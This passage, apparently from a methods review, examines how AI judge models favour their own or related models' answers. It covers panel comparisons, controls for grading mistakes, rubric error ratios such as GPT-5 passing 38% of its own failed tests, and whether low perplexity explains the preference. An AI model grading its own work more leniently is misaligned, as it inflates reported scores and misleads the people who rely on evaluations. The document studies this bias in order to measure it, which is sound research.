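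Another way to use a panel is to keep the answer fixed and change the judge. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, did this for model families, with judges that graded their relatives' answers but never their own. They had judges from four families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi) compare answers from all four, and treated the average support that judge family j gave candidate family c as

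support(j, c) = 0.5 + b(c) + γ(j, c)

where b is the general strength of the candidate's answers and γ is any extra support from that particular judge. Comparing how much a Qwen judge supports Qwen with how much it supports the other families leaves b in the result. Comparing how much different judges support Qwen cancels it. The first comparison gave a score of 0.160 for Qwen and −0.004 for Yi, and across the four families these scores correlated at 0.95 with the strength of the answers. The second gave 0.076 for both. Yi's preference for its own family was as large as Qwen's, but its weaker answers had concealed it.

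*The Judge Is Not Impartial* applies the same idea to ranks. It subtracts the rank a judge gives its own answer from the average rank the other judges give that answer. All eight judges favoured themselves, by 1.22 positions on average and by as much as 2.94 for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Ranks remove differences in leniency, which distort scores. For example, GPT-5.6 Terra scored its own answers 0.75 points lower than other judges did, on a scale of 0 to 5, but ranked them above 93.7% of its rivals' answers. However, ranks limit how much bias can be measured. The other judges already placed Opus's answers second on average, so Opus could have raised them by only about one position, and it raised them by 0.97. Its bias may be stronger than that figure suggests, so comparing it with Sol's 2.94 could exaggerate the difference between the two judges.

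Every panel method assumes that the other models' errors cancel out. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) tested this on items with known labels and found that the judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.391. The number of independent votes in a panel of k judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ is roughly

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

For nine judges this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. Adding judges does not help if they share a bias. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), AI judges' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for human raters. Shared bias is a serious weakness for research on familiar text, because if models from different families all favour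 the same familiar phrasing, subtracting the panel's verdict from the judge's removes that preference from the measurement and makes the judge appear fair.

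## Separating favouritism from mistakes on hard questions

A high harmful rate may come from plain error, because it is based only on questions that the judge itself answered wrongly and may be unable to grade. Judges have this difficulty with maths answers. In *From Calculation to Adjudication* (2024), they were right more than 95% of the time when both answers were correct, but at most about 80% of the time when only one was. They also had trouble noticing when both were wrong.

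### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg and colleagues designed a control for such mistakes, which they call the evaluator quality baseline. They define self-preference as the extra probability that a judge votes for its own inferior answer, compared with a similarly inferior answer from another model. Suppose the answer to a problem is 48. The judge wrote 36, and a second model, the reference, wrote 48. The procedure is then:

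1. Show the judge its own 36 beside the reference's 48, in both orders, and average the probability it gives to a vote for 36. Say this is 0.60.
2. Find another model that also got the problem wrong, for example by writing 40. Show the judge this 40 beside the same 48. Say the probability of a vote for 40 is 0.55.
3. Subtract the second probability from the first. The judge's excess support for its own wrong answer is 0.05.

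If several other models failed the problem, Roytburg and colleagues average over those models. They repeat this for every problem on which the judge lost to the reference, then test whether the average excess is above zero. A judge that chose at random whenever it couldn't solve a problem would have a harmful rate of 50% and an excess of 0.

They applied this to the data and methods of four earlier studies, with 16 models, nine datasets and 37,448 pairs of answers. On average, the subtraction removed 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and only 51% of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. Chae and colleagues take this to suggest that most reported self-preference may come from faulty measurement. The average covers very different results:

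| Judge and task | Probability of voting for its own losing answer | For other models' losing answers | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths (MATH500) | 54.1% | 34.1% | 20.0 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, maths (MATH500) | 21.4% | 25.2% | −3.8 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general knowledge (MMLU) | 65.4% | 42.1% | 23.3 |
| Gemma-2-27B, programming (MBPP+) | 41.0% | 32.6% | 8.4 |
| GPT-4, news summaries (XSUM) | 47.2% | 70.0% | −22.8 |

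Qwen2.5-72B's 54.1% is lower than the 86% that Chen and colleagues reported for the same judge and problems, partly because Roytburg and colleagues averaged probabilities, while Chen and colleagues counted verdicts and gave every opponent equal weight. The results for single opponents show why the control matters. Against Mistral-7B's correct solutions, Qwen gave its own wrong answers a 99.6% chance of winning, but it also gave other models' wrong answers 94.7%, so the first figure is not strong evidence of favouritism. Qwen apparently chose almost anything over Mistral's correct solutions. Against GPT-3.5-Turbo, it gave its own wrong answers 96.5% and other models' only 57.7%, a gap that is harder to explain by the difficulty of the questions.

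### How much weight the 89.6% can bear

The 89.6% matches a plain average of the percentage drops for 50 combinations of judge and task, excluding the news summaries. A judge with 20 failed answers therefore counts as much as one with 2,341. Some drops exceed 100% because a judge that favours other models' wrong answers over its own gets a negative score. Capping each drop at 100% would still give an average of about 85%.

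The 89.6% reduction is measured against the judge's whole probability of voting for its own losing answer, which would be 50% for a judge choosing at random. A reduction of that size does not make the remaining favouritism negligible. Qwen2.5-72B's measured self-preference on maths fell by 63%, but the model was still 20 percentage points more likely to vote for its own wrong answer than for someone else's.

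The loss of statistical significance is also weaker evidence than it sounds, because good models produce few failures to study. On MATH500, each judge had between 20 and 144 failed answers. Qwen2.5-7B had an excess of 9.4 points on 29 failures, which narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.051). Only two of the 11 judges had a significant excess on MATH500, but seven did on MMLU. All three judges tested on translation and truthfulness had a significant excess on both tasks. Subtracting the control also changed which judges looked worst. On programming, Qwen2.5-72B had the third-lowest harmful rate of 11 judges before the subtraction and the largest excess after it.

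GPT-4's result on news summaries has another weakness. The procedure requires both the judge's answer and the substitute to lose to the same reference, but one may lose narrowly and the other badly. GPT-4's substitutes came from Llama 3.1 405B, DeepSeek-V3 and Hermes 3 405B, all more than a year newer than GPT-4. Their losing summaries may have been better than GPT-4's, in which case a fair judge would have given them more support. The −22.8 is therefore poor evidence either that GPT-4 is biased against itself or that it has no bias in its own favour.

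Roytburg and colleagues checked the matching in several ways. Judges with high win rates tended to have substitutes with high win rates (a correlation of 0.85), and leaving out substitutes from the judge's own family barely changed the results. The most informative check used only substitutes that gave the same wrong answer as the judge. If both answered 36, agreement with that answer would favour both equally, so any remaining excess must come from something else. Averaged over maths, MMLU and programming, Qwen2.5-72B's excess fell from 12.8 points to 7.9, while Qwen2.5-32B's hardly changed, from 11.6 to 11.8. Agreement with the judge's answer may therefore explain part of the larger model's preference, but not all of it. When the substitutes came only from the two models closest to the judge in accuracy, the larger model's excess was again 7.9 points, but the smaller one's fell to 3.9,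 with a standard error of the same size.

Roytburg and colleagues also measured the uncertainty of the judge's votes using entropy, which is highest when the judge gives each answer 50% and zero when it is sure. On questions the judge had failed, its entropy when grading its own answer correlated closely with its entropy when grading a substitute (0.85). They see this as a sign that difficulty drives the votes. But entropy doesn't measure which answer the judge prefers. If a judge gives its own wrong answer 70% in one comparison and another model's wrong answer 30% in the other, the entropy is the same in both, despite a 40-point bias towards its own answer.

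### Grading one criterion at a time

Pombal and colleagues looked for self-preference in rubric-based evaluation. They had 12 models from the Gemma 3, Llama 4, Qwen 3, GPT and Claude 4.5 families grade one another's answers and their own. A program can check every verdict on two of their benchmarks. IFEval has 541 requests with instructions such as "no commas", and their subset of LiveCodeBench has 177 programming problems with 5,685 tests, each used as a criterion.

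Their measure starts from the criteria that an answer fails, and asks how often the judge wrongly marks them as met:

ratio = (error rate on the judge's own failures) / (average error rate on the failures of models outside its family)

A lenient judge has high error rates in both places, so leniency alone gives a ratio of about 1. GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench was 20.15, by far the highest. It passed 128 of the 337 tests that its own programs had failed, or 38.0%, compared with an average of 1.9% for programs by unrelated models. The error rates for several judges show what the ratio captures and what it conceals:

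| Judge on LiveCodeBench | Own failed tests marked as passed | Unrelated models' failed tests marked as passed | Ratio | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 36.1 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 16.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 13.0 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.0% | 22.3% | 1.71 | 15.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 19.9 |
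| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | −1.3 |

Claude Haiku 4.5 overlooked its own failures as often as GPT-5 did, but its ratio is only 1.71 because it also overlooked many of the other models' failures. GPT-5's ratio is so high largely because GPT-5 is an excellent judge of other models' programs. Overall, 97% of its verdicts were correct, the highest share among the 12 judges. Llama 4 Maverick has a modest ratio, while GPT-oss-120B, OpenAI's open-weight model, has a ratio of almost 6, but Llama 4 Maverick gives its own programs more unearned credit in absolute terms.

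The pattern on IFEval was much weaker. Eleven of the 12 ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly above it. GPT-5's ratio was 1.47, based on seven errors in 32 failed instructions, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.48 to 2.53.

### Stronger models make subtler mistakes

GPT-5 may miss its own bugs because they are hard for any judge to find. Pombal and colleagues measured how hard each program was to grade by the share of the 12 judges' verdicts that were correct. About 65% of GPT-5's failed tests belonged to programs on which fewer than 70% of verdicts were correct, compared with 19% for the small Gemma 3 4B. Across the 12 models, those that passed more tests had failures harder to judge (a correlation of −0.71 between pass rate and judges' accuracy). GPT-oss-120B overlooked failures in GPT-5's programs more often than in its own. The ratio of 20.15 therefore partly reflects the difference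 between GPT-5's subtle bugs and the obvious bugs of weaker models.

The results by program length support the same conclusion. Across all 12 judges, the ratio on LiveCodeBench was 0.90 for the shortest quarter of the judges' own programs and 5.32 for the longest quarter. Longer programs are probably harder to check, though they could also contain more of the judge's characteristic style.

To control for difficulty, Pombal and colleagues grouped programs by how often judges graded them correctly, then recalculated the ratio within each group. GPT-5's ratio was 13.7 in the 50–60% band, 14.7 in the 60–70% band and 7.4 in the 70–80% band. It was 0 in the 80–90% band because GPT-5 caught all of its own failures there. GPT-oss-120B's ratio fell to 1.1 in the 50–60% band and 2.0 in the 60–70% band, both too close to 1 to show a bias. Difficulty could therefore explain much of GPT-oss-120B's ratio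 on these programs, but only part of GPT-5's.

A stricter comparison pairs GPT-5 with one capable model at a time and uses only the criteria that both failed:

| GPT-5 compared with | Ratio, all failed tests (LiveCodeBench) | Ratio, tests both failed (95% interval) | Ratio, criteria both failed (HealthBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-oss-120B | 5.49 | 7.14 (3.92 to 23.52) | 1.30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 6.23 | 5.45 (3.07 to 12.80) | 1.46 |
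| Qwen 3 235B | 19.05 | 12.33 (6.45 to 39.00) | 1.44 |

The LiveCodeBench comparisons use between 209 and 247 tests each, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but none of the intervals comes near 1. GPT-5 was at least five times as likely to pass its own program as the other program, even though both had failed the same test.

This is good evidence that the difficulty of the question doesn't fully explain the result. It doesn't show favouritism, though, because two programs can fail the same test for different reasons. GPT-5 missed the bug in its own program when writing it, and the same weakness may make it miss the bug when grading. The other program may contain a bug that GPT-5 would never have written and can easily detect. Roytburg and colleagues required the same wrong answer in one of their checks, which partly separates blind spots from favouritism. Pombal and colleagues had no equivalent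 check for programs, though they did test perplexity and self-recognition as explanations.

More reasoning made some judges more accurate, but it did not always reduce measured favouritism. When Pombal and colleagues set Claude Sonnet 4.5's reasoning effort to high, its accuracy on IFEval rose from 84% to 92%. Its ratio also rose, from 0.98 to 1.63, because its errors on other models' answers fell faster than its errors on its own. When Roytburg and colleagues had judges reason step by step, Llama-3.3-70B's excess on MMLU fell from 23.3 points to 9.7, but Qwen2.5-7B's excess on maths rose from 9.4 to 18.9. The sets of failed answers differed in size between these conditions, so the changes may not come from reasoning alone. Lower harmful rates with reasoning, such as those Chen and colleagues found, may owe more to better general judgement than to less favouritism.

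### Effects on medical scores

These errors can distort a model's published score on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations. Its 48,562 grading criteria include subjective ones, such as whether the tone suits the patient. Pombal and colleagues compared each judge's score for a model with a reference score, then subtracted the judge's average gap to remove the effect of general leniency. On a 100-point scale, Gemma 3 4B overrated itself by 10.9 points, GPT-5 by 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 by 1.5. Llama 4 Maverick's error was close to zero, and Gemma 3 12B underrated itself by 2.1.

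Some of Gemma 3 4B's bonus does not depend on the judge, since four judges from the Llama and Qwen families also gave it 3 to 5 points too many. GPT-5's bonus would not have changed its rank, because the model led the next one by 8 points on the reference scores. But Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 3 30B were within 1.5 points of one another, so a shift of 4.6 points would be enough to reorder them.

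Self-preference also varied with the subject of the criterion. In a regression that controlled for each judge's leniency and each conversation's difficulty, grading its own answer raised a judge's odds of error about 2.1 times as much on emergency referrals and on global health as on criteria with no theme. The factor for communication was 6.5, but the interval runs from about 1.1 to 38, so the size of that effect is largely unknown. The effect was only 8% larger for criteria that describe a fault, such as "is overly verbose".

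### Why the two studies give such different figures

Much of the gap between "89.6% removed" and "20 times as likely" comes from how the two results are calculated. Roytburg and colleagues report how much of a judge's error rate on its own failures also appears on other models' failures. Pombal and colleagues divide one rate by the other. Under the first calculation, Pombal and colleagues' error rates give an average of 89% across judges on IFEval, very close to Roytburg and colleagues' figure. On LiveCodeBench the average is 68%, and for GPT-5 alone it is 5%. Under the second calculation, Roytburg and colleagues' result for Qwen2.5-72B on MATH500 becomes a ratio of about 1.6.

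The choice of models explains more of the difference. Most of Roytburg and colleagues' judges were open models from 2024 with 72 billion parameters or fewer, and some of the strongest had the largest excess. Pombal and colleagues' judges included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the extreme ratios came from GPT-5 and a smaller related model. Both results fit the idea that as judges improve, ordinary mistakes on other models' answers become rare and mistakes on their own answers make up more of the mistakes that remain. But much of the evidence comes from GPT-5, and Qwen 3 235B, also a large model, had a ratio below 1 on LiveCodeBench.

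The difference in format can't explain why Pombal and colleagues found the stronger bias. When they tried several formats on IFEval, self-preference was considerably worse in pairwise comparison, which Roytburg and colleagues used, than with rubrics. All else being equal, Roytburg and colleagues should have found more of it.

### Labels made by other models

Both controls depend on knowing which answers are worse. A computer checked the answers for maths, multiple choice and programming, but other models judged the open-ended tasks. Roytburg and colleagues used GPT-5 to decide which news summaries were better, and the three-model panel from *Beyond the Surface* for translation, truthfulness and general requests. The three models agreed with each other fairly well, with a kappa between 0.60 and 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But some of that agreement may reflect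 shared errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) examined 92 errors by one grading model on HealthBench and found that three other judges repeated its wrong verdict 55.8% of the time, compared with the 27.5% expected if their errors were independent.

If the labelling models undervalue a good answer by the judge, the judge's correct vote for it counts as harmful self-preference. Subtracting the votes for a substitute cancels this error only if the labelling models undervalue the substitute equally. The labels can also hide self-preference. Pombal and colleagues' reference for HealthBench was a majority vote of five models, each from a different family, so a model from the judge's family, sometimes the judge itself, helped decide what counted as an error. When they removed the judge's family from the vote, GPT-oss-120B's ratio rose from 1.00, which suggested no bias, to 1.26,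 and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67.

Human labels avoid this problem, and Awuni and colleagues used some in their study of model families. On 248 pairs where two human annotators had agreed, they estimated that a shared family made a judge's odds of supporting an answer about 1.45 times as high, or 1.47 times after controlling for the human verdict. The quality that people could see therefore didn't explain the preference. The annotators agreed only moderately across all the pairs they labelled (a kappa of 0.48), so they may have missed some differences in quality.

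*The Judge Is Not Impartial* compares how different judges rank the same answer, so it doesn't need quality labels, but this brings back the confound that Roytburg and colleagues tried to remove. If GPT-5.6 Sol ranks its own mistaken medical answer too high, it may be favouring its own writing, or it may be repeating a mistake that the other judges don't make. To separate these explanations, GPT-5.6 Sol would also have to rank another model's answer that contains the same mistake.

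## Testing whether low perplexity explains the preference

Some judges still favour their own text after researchers have allowed for ordinary mistakes. Testing whether low perplexity is the reason takes four steps:

1. Measure how surprising each answer is to the judge. Put the request in front of the answer, and average the surprise over the answer's tokens only.
2. Hold length and quality fixed, either by pairing answers that match on both or by including both in a regression.
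3. Compare the judge's choices with human choices on the same pairs. Good answers are often predictable, so people will also tend to choose predictable ones, and only the judge's extra preference counts as bias.
4. Compare the judge's own answers with other models' answers of equal perplexity. If perplexity is the whole explanation, authorship should make no further difference.

Scoring texts without their prompts can make short texts look more surprising than long ones. Nik Khah and Bahreini (2026), in *Is the Judge Its Twin?*, at first scored short stories this way. The first tokens of a story are then hard to predict, because nothing before them indicates what the text is about. Suppose the first token has a surprise of 6 nats (the unit of surprise when using natural logarithms) and every later token has a surprise of 2. A story of 200 tokens averages 2.02 nats per token, but a story of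 one token averages 6. In their data, a story consisting only of the word "Silence" scored 6.2 nats per token, a perplexity of almost 500. Many judges prefer longer answers, so without the prompt, a preference for length could be mistaken for a preference for low perplexity.

Another common problem is that companies often keep their models' token probabilities private, so researchers substitute another model's. This shows whether a judge prefers text that is predictable to language models in general, but that preference would lead it to favour many models' writing, including its own. A judge that favours its own writing over theirs must be responding to how predictable the text is to the judge itself.

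### Evidence that judges overrate predictable text

Three studies that first appeared in 2024 found that judges give predictable text more credit than people do. Wataoka and colleagues tested six open models from 2023 as judges. They calculated the perplexity of both answers in each Chatbot Arena pair, given the request. They then sorted the pairs into bins by the difference in perplexity and counted how often the judge and the human voters chose answer A in each bin. Vicuna-7B, Vicuna-13B, Koala-13B and oasst-pythia-12B all favored the lower-perplexity answer more strongly than people did. The results for Dolly and StableLM were weaker or less clear.

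To test whether authorship affected the judges' choices, Wataoka and colleagues separated the pairs that included the judge's own answer from those that didn't. At the same difference in perplexity, the four judges chose an answer about equally often whether or not they had written it. All six models also assigned lower perplexity to their own answers on average. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that self-preference is essentially a preference for low perplexity.

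Voters' mistakes can make a fair judge look biased here too. If the lower-perplexity answer is better in 80% of the pairs in a bin, a judge that is always right will choose it 80% of the time, but voters who get 10% of pairs wrong will choose it only 74% of the time (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1). Voter error is unlikely to explain the whole result, since small models from 2023 probably made more mistakes than people did, but it would be a more serious problem with a strong judge. The bins also don't hold answer length fixed.

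The judge oasst-pythia-12B also fits the explanation poorly. It tended to favour low-perplexity answers, and its own answers were easier for it to predict, yet its self-preference score was negative. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because the score depends partly on how often people preferred the judge's own answers, as GPT-4's counts showed.

Wataoka and colleagues had no perplexities for GPT-4, so they also tested judges from the Llama 2 and Llama 3 families. Perplexity affected all of these models' judgments more than it affected people's. But Chatbot Arena had no human votes on answers by these models, so they could not use these judges to test whether authorship matters.

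Ohi, Kaneko and colleagues (2024), in *Likelihood-based Mitigation of Evaluation Bias in Large Language Models*, expressed the tendency as a single number, which they needed to test a remedy. They put the judge's scores and human scores on the same scale, subtracted one from the other, and calculated

bias = rank correlation (log-likelihood of the text, judge's score − human score)

A positive bias score means that the judge tends to overrate likely text and underrate unlikely text. GPT-3.5 scored 0.38 on English sentences generated from structured data and 0.43 on corrections of ungrammatical sentences, compared with 0.17 and 0.21 for Llama 2 13B. One sentence, "The Motor sport of Vision is in Fawkham", ranked 541st out of 568 for likelihood. People gave it 85 out of 100, but the judge gave it 2.46 out of 5.

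On the first task, the correlation was highest when the judges graded relevance (0.43 for GPT-3.5 and 0.28 for Llama 2) and lower when they graded fluency (0.26 and 0.20). This makes sense if likelihood is a reasonable guide to fluency, which people also reward, but a poor guide to whether a sentence matches its source data.

Ohi and colleagues used the likelihood of the whole text without averaging over its tokens, so length may account for some of the correlation. Because longer texts tend to have lower likelihoods, a judge that marked long sentences down more than people did would also get a positive score. GPT-3.5 showed the larger bias, but they had no likelihoods for it and used Llama 2's instead. The result suggests that GPT-3.5 overrates text that is likely under language models in general, but it does little to explain why a judge would favour its own text over another model's.

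Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara (2024), in *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators*, found a similar pattern with GPT-4 as judge. They used 16 machine-written summaries of each of 100 news articles, which experts had already rated. They grouped the summaries by rating and calculated the average perplexity of each group, with OpenAI's older text-davinci-003 standing in for GPT-4. The results for coherence were:

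| Coherence rating | Summary perplexity, GPT-4's ratings | Summary perplexity, experts' ratings | Article perplexity, GPT-4's ratings | Article perplexity, experts' ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8.15 | 6.80 | 8.32 | 7.67 |
| 3 | 7.60 | 6.58 | 8.09 | 7.73 |
| 4 | 6.44 | 6.37 | 7.72 | 7.81 |
| 5 | 5.34 | 6.36 | 6.51 | 7.63 |

Summaries that GPT-4 rated 5 had a much lower average perplexity than those it rated 2, while the difference was small for the experts' ratings. GPT-4 also gave higher ratings to summaries of predictable articles, while the experts' ratings had no clear relation to the articles' perplexity. A summary shouldn't get credit for how predictable its article is, so this looks like bias. But summaries borrow wording from their articles, and less predictable articles may lead to faults in the summary that the experts missed.

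Comparing the average perplexity at each rating can also mislead when two graders use the scale differently. If GPT-4 gives a 5 to very few summaries and the experts give it to many, the summaries GPT-4 rates 5 will have a more extreme average perplexity, even if perplexity affects both graders equally. Stureborg and colleagues found that GPT-4 was much stricter than the experts about factual consistency. None of the three studies tested the low-perplexity explanation on GPT-4 using GPT-4's own perplexities, although GPT-4 was the most biased judge that Wataoka and colleagues measured.

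### Authorship at equal perplexity

Awuni and colleagues ran a better-controlled test of authorship, although their judges graded answers from related models rather than their own. They used each judge to calculate the average log-probability per token of every answer. It was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own family and −1.38 for answers from other families (perplexities of about 2 and 4), so text from related models was much easier to predict.

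In a regression that controlled for candidate strength, length and similarity of style, answers from the judge's own model family had about 1.35 times the odds of being preferred (a coefficient of 0.299). Adding predictability to the regression reduced this to 1.12 times (a coefficient of 0.116). The coefficient shrank by 61% but was still statistically significant (p = 0.006).

The 61% is not the share of the preference that low perplexity causes, because adding a variable to this kind of regression can change the other coefficients even if the variable has no causal role. Shared training data might also lead a judge both to predict a text more easily and to prefer it. On the other hand, Awuni and colleagues scored only the first 400 characters of each answer. If that is an imprecise measure of the whole answer's predictability, some of the effect of predictability will remain in the family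 coefficient. The result shows that judges favour models from their own family largely where they also find the text predictable. It doesn't show whether authorship would still have an effect if predictability were measured better.

Pombal and colleagues took a simpler approach. They sorted the answers that each judge graded into four equal groups by perplexity, then recalculated their self-preference ratio, in which 1 means no bias, within each group. If low perplexity were the whole explanation, the ratio should be close to 1 among answers of similar perplexity. In the lowest-perplexity group it was:

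| Benchmark | Ratio in the lowest-perplexity quarter | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1.48 | 1.10 to 2.61 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 1.03 | 1.01 to 1.06 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 0.94 | 0.89 to 1.03 |

Few of the judges' own answers fell into the other three groups, so those ratios are unreliable. In the third quarter on LiveCodeBench, for example, the ratio was 17.63, with an interval from 0 to 44.

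The programming result counts against perplexity as a complete explanation, but a quarter of all answers still covers a range of perplexities, and the judge's own programs may be at the low end. The comparison also doesn't control for difficulty, so some of the 1.48 may come from bugs that are hard to spot. The nine judges all had public weights, so the analysis leaves out the most biased judge, GPT-5, whose ratio was 20.15. GPT-4, the most biased judge in 2024, was also missing from that year's test.

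Chae and colleagues found even less self-preference that perplexity could explain. When their judges didn't know who had written each text, apparent self-preference was no longer significant after controlling for the quality of the selected text and the severity of the judge. Self-preference appeared only when labels named an author, and perplexity can't explain why a label changes the score of an identical text.

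### Answers in different languages

Comparing languages can also show whether perplexity explains a judge's preferences, because some languages are much harder for models to predict than others. Many judges favour answers in English. In *Fairness or Fluency?*, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) tested whether this preference is just a preference for low perplexity. They took multiple-choice questions that professionals had translated into 14 languages, then asked judges to choose between an English answer and one in another language, telling them to ignore the language.

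Zhou and colleagues controlled for the format of an answer when they measured perplexity, which the other studies did not do. If a model would normally write "The first statement is true", the bare answer "True" may have high perplexity only because of its format. They therefore had the judge answer each question in its own words, and used GPT-4.1 to rephrase both candidate answers to match. They then calculated perplexity only over the words that carried the answer, such as "true".

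For M-Prometheus-14B, a model trained to grade text in many languages, the correlation between its preference and the difference in log-perplexity was only about −0.3 to −0.4. Perplexity therefore accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in preference (the square of the correlation). At the same perplexity difference, the model was also more likely to choose an English answer over a Chinese one than over another English one.

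Zhou and colleagues estimated how much language explains beyond perplexity by comparing a regression on perplexity alone with one on perplexity and language. Language added the most for languages with little training data, such as Yoruba, and much less for Chinese. They acknowledge that errors in the rewritten answers could make perplexity look less important than it is. The study shows that a judge can favour a familiar kind of text for reasons that perplexity doesn't capture, but it can't show what causes self-preference because it examined a preference for a language, not for a judge's own writing.

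### Judges at different stages of training

Nik Khah and Bahreini looked for the point in training at which a judge might acquire a taste for predictable text. They used two families of models with 7 billion parameters, OLMo-2 and Zephyr, whose developers have released a copy from each stage:

- the base model, which has learned only to predict text;
- SFT (supervised fine-tuning), in which the model imitates example answers;
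- DPO (direct preference optimization), in which it learns from pairs of answers that someone has ranked;
- for OLMo-2 only, a final stage of reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

This training made the models' own stories more predictable, so it might have given them a matching taste as judges.

Each judge compared 200 pairs of very short stories by the other family. Base models can't reliably follow instructions, so Nik Khah and Bahreini showed a judge both stories and read off the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as the next token. They averaged over both orders and fitted

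probability of choosing x = a + b × (surprise of x − surprise of y) + c × (log length of x − log length of y)

A negative b means that the judge prefers the more predictable of two equally long stories.

Before interpreting any slope, they checked that the judges could do the task at all. Each judge saw 60 stories beside copies with the words in random order. To pass, it had to choose the intact story at least 80% of the time, with the lower end of the 95% confidence interval above 50%. The wording of the question made a large difference:

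| Judge | Chose the intact story as "better" | Chose the intact story as "more creative" | Slope b for "better" | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 base | 100% | 95% | −0.057 | −0.12 to −0.01 |
| OLMo-2 SFT | 97% | 47% | −0.048 | −0.11 to 0.01 |
| OLMo-2 DPO | 98% | 47% | −0.064 | −0.16 to 0.03 |
| OLMo-2 final | 98% | 48% | −0.069 | −0.18 to 0.03 |
| Zephyr base | 97% | 88% | 0.024 | −0.01 to 0.06 |
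| Zephyr SFT | 88% | 13% | 0.023 | −0.02 to 0.08 |
| Zephyr DPO | 98% | 40% | 0.076 | −0.03 to 0.20 |

Every judge passed when asked which story was better, but no trained judge passed when asked which was more creative. Zephyr SFT chose the scrambled words as more creative 87% of the time, perhaps because it treated "creative" as "unusual". A researcher who asked only about creativity might have concluded that training makes judges prefer surprising text.

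The slopes for "better" are small. Nik Khah and Bahreini also measured surprise with the judge family's own base model, and by that measure the OLMo-2 base judge has a slope of −0.059. The average pair differed by 0.45 nats per token, so the effect is about 2.6 percentage points (0.059 × 0.45). A judge that would otherwise be undecided would choose the more predictable story about 52.6% of the time.

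No trained judge leaned towards predictable stories much more than its base model did. The estimates are uncertain because there were only ten writing prompts, so Nik Khah and Bahreini calculated one-sided 95% upper bounds on the increase. For an average pair, the highest bound was 2.7 points, for OLMo-2's final model. For the pairs that differed most in surprise, the bounds reached about 5 points in both families. These bounds apply only to what training added. OLMo-2's base model already leaned 2.6 points towards predictable stories, and the estimates are too uncertain to rule out that training doubled this.

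Even a small slope could matter for self-preference if the difference in surprise is large. Awuni and colleagues found a gap in surprise of 0.69 nats between answers from a judge's own family and other answers. A slope of 0.059 would turn that gap into about 4 points, compared with the average own-family advantage of 6.7 points in their study. The two studies used different models and kinds of text, so this is only a rough estimate of the possible effect. Nik Khah and Bahreini didn't test self-preference directly, because no judge evaluated stories by its own family.

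Nik Khah and Bahreini's main experiment also can't show whether the judges responded to predictability itself. The two stories in a pair always came from different training stages, and stories from later stages were more predictable. A judge that liked later-stage stories for some other reason would also seem to like predictable text. When they added the difference in stage to the regression, the slopes for OLMo-2's DPO and final judges changed from negative to slightly positive (0.009 and 0.011). They therefore don't claim that the trained judges prefer either more or less predictable text.

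### Changing predictability without changing quality

A cleaner experiment would use stories by one writer at one stage that differ in predictability but are equally good. Nik Khah and Bahreini tried to produce such pairs with Zephyr's final model in three ways. They asked it for a response that it would give less than 10% of the time. They raised the sampling temperature, which makes a model choose unlikely tokens more often. They also searched its ordinary stories for pairs that happened to differ. The two of them then rated sample stories for coherence from 1 to 5, without knowing which story was which:

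| Method | Average increase in surprise (nats per token) | Coherence of stories meant to be less predictable | Coherence of the stories paired with them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking for an improbable response | −0.031 | not rated | not rated |
| Raising the temperature from 1.0 to 1.3 | 0.768 | 2, 3, 4, 4 | 5, 5, 5, 5 |
| Selecting from ordinary stories | 0.176 | 4.5, 1, 2, 4 | 2, 3.5, 4, 3 |

Asking for less predictable stories made no reliable difference, and if anything the stories came out slightly more predictable. The other two methods did make stories less predictable, but they also produced broken ones. In one story, a map shows a river that has not existed for centuries, according to the next line. Nik Khah and Bahreini had decided in advance that every less predictable story must score at least 3, with a median of at least 4. Both sets failed, so they never showed the pairs to a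 judge.

The two raters thought the more predictable story was better in six of the eight pairs, so a judge that chose the same stories might have been right, and its choices would not be evidence of bias. However, one small model wrote the stories, and the pairs were chosen to be extreme. A stronger model might write surprising stories that still hold together.

Research on document search has gone further in deliberately changing perplexity. In *Perplexity Trap*, Wang, Dai and colleagues (2025) studied retrievers, models that score how relevant a document is to a query. Retrievers often rank a language model's rewrite of a document above the human original, even when the meaning is the same. Wang and colleagues had Llama 2 rewrite human documents at different temperatures. Lower temperatures gave lower perplexity and higher relevance scores, with correlations stronger than −0.8 in all three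 collections. These correlations use averages for each temperature, which hide the variation between individual documents, so they are not comparable with the −0.3 to −0.4 that Zhou and colleagues found for single pairs.

Wang and colleagues then estimated a causal effect with two-stage regression, a method for separating the effect of one variable from others that change with it. The first stage predicts a document's perplexity only from whether a person or a language model wrote it. The second uses that prediction to explain the relevance score. Because there are only two kinds of author, the result amounts to

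effect of perplexity = (difference in average relevance score) / (difference in average perplexity)

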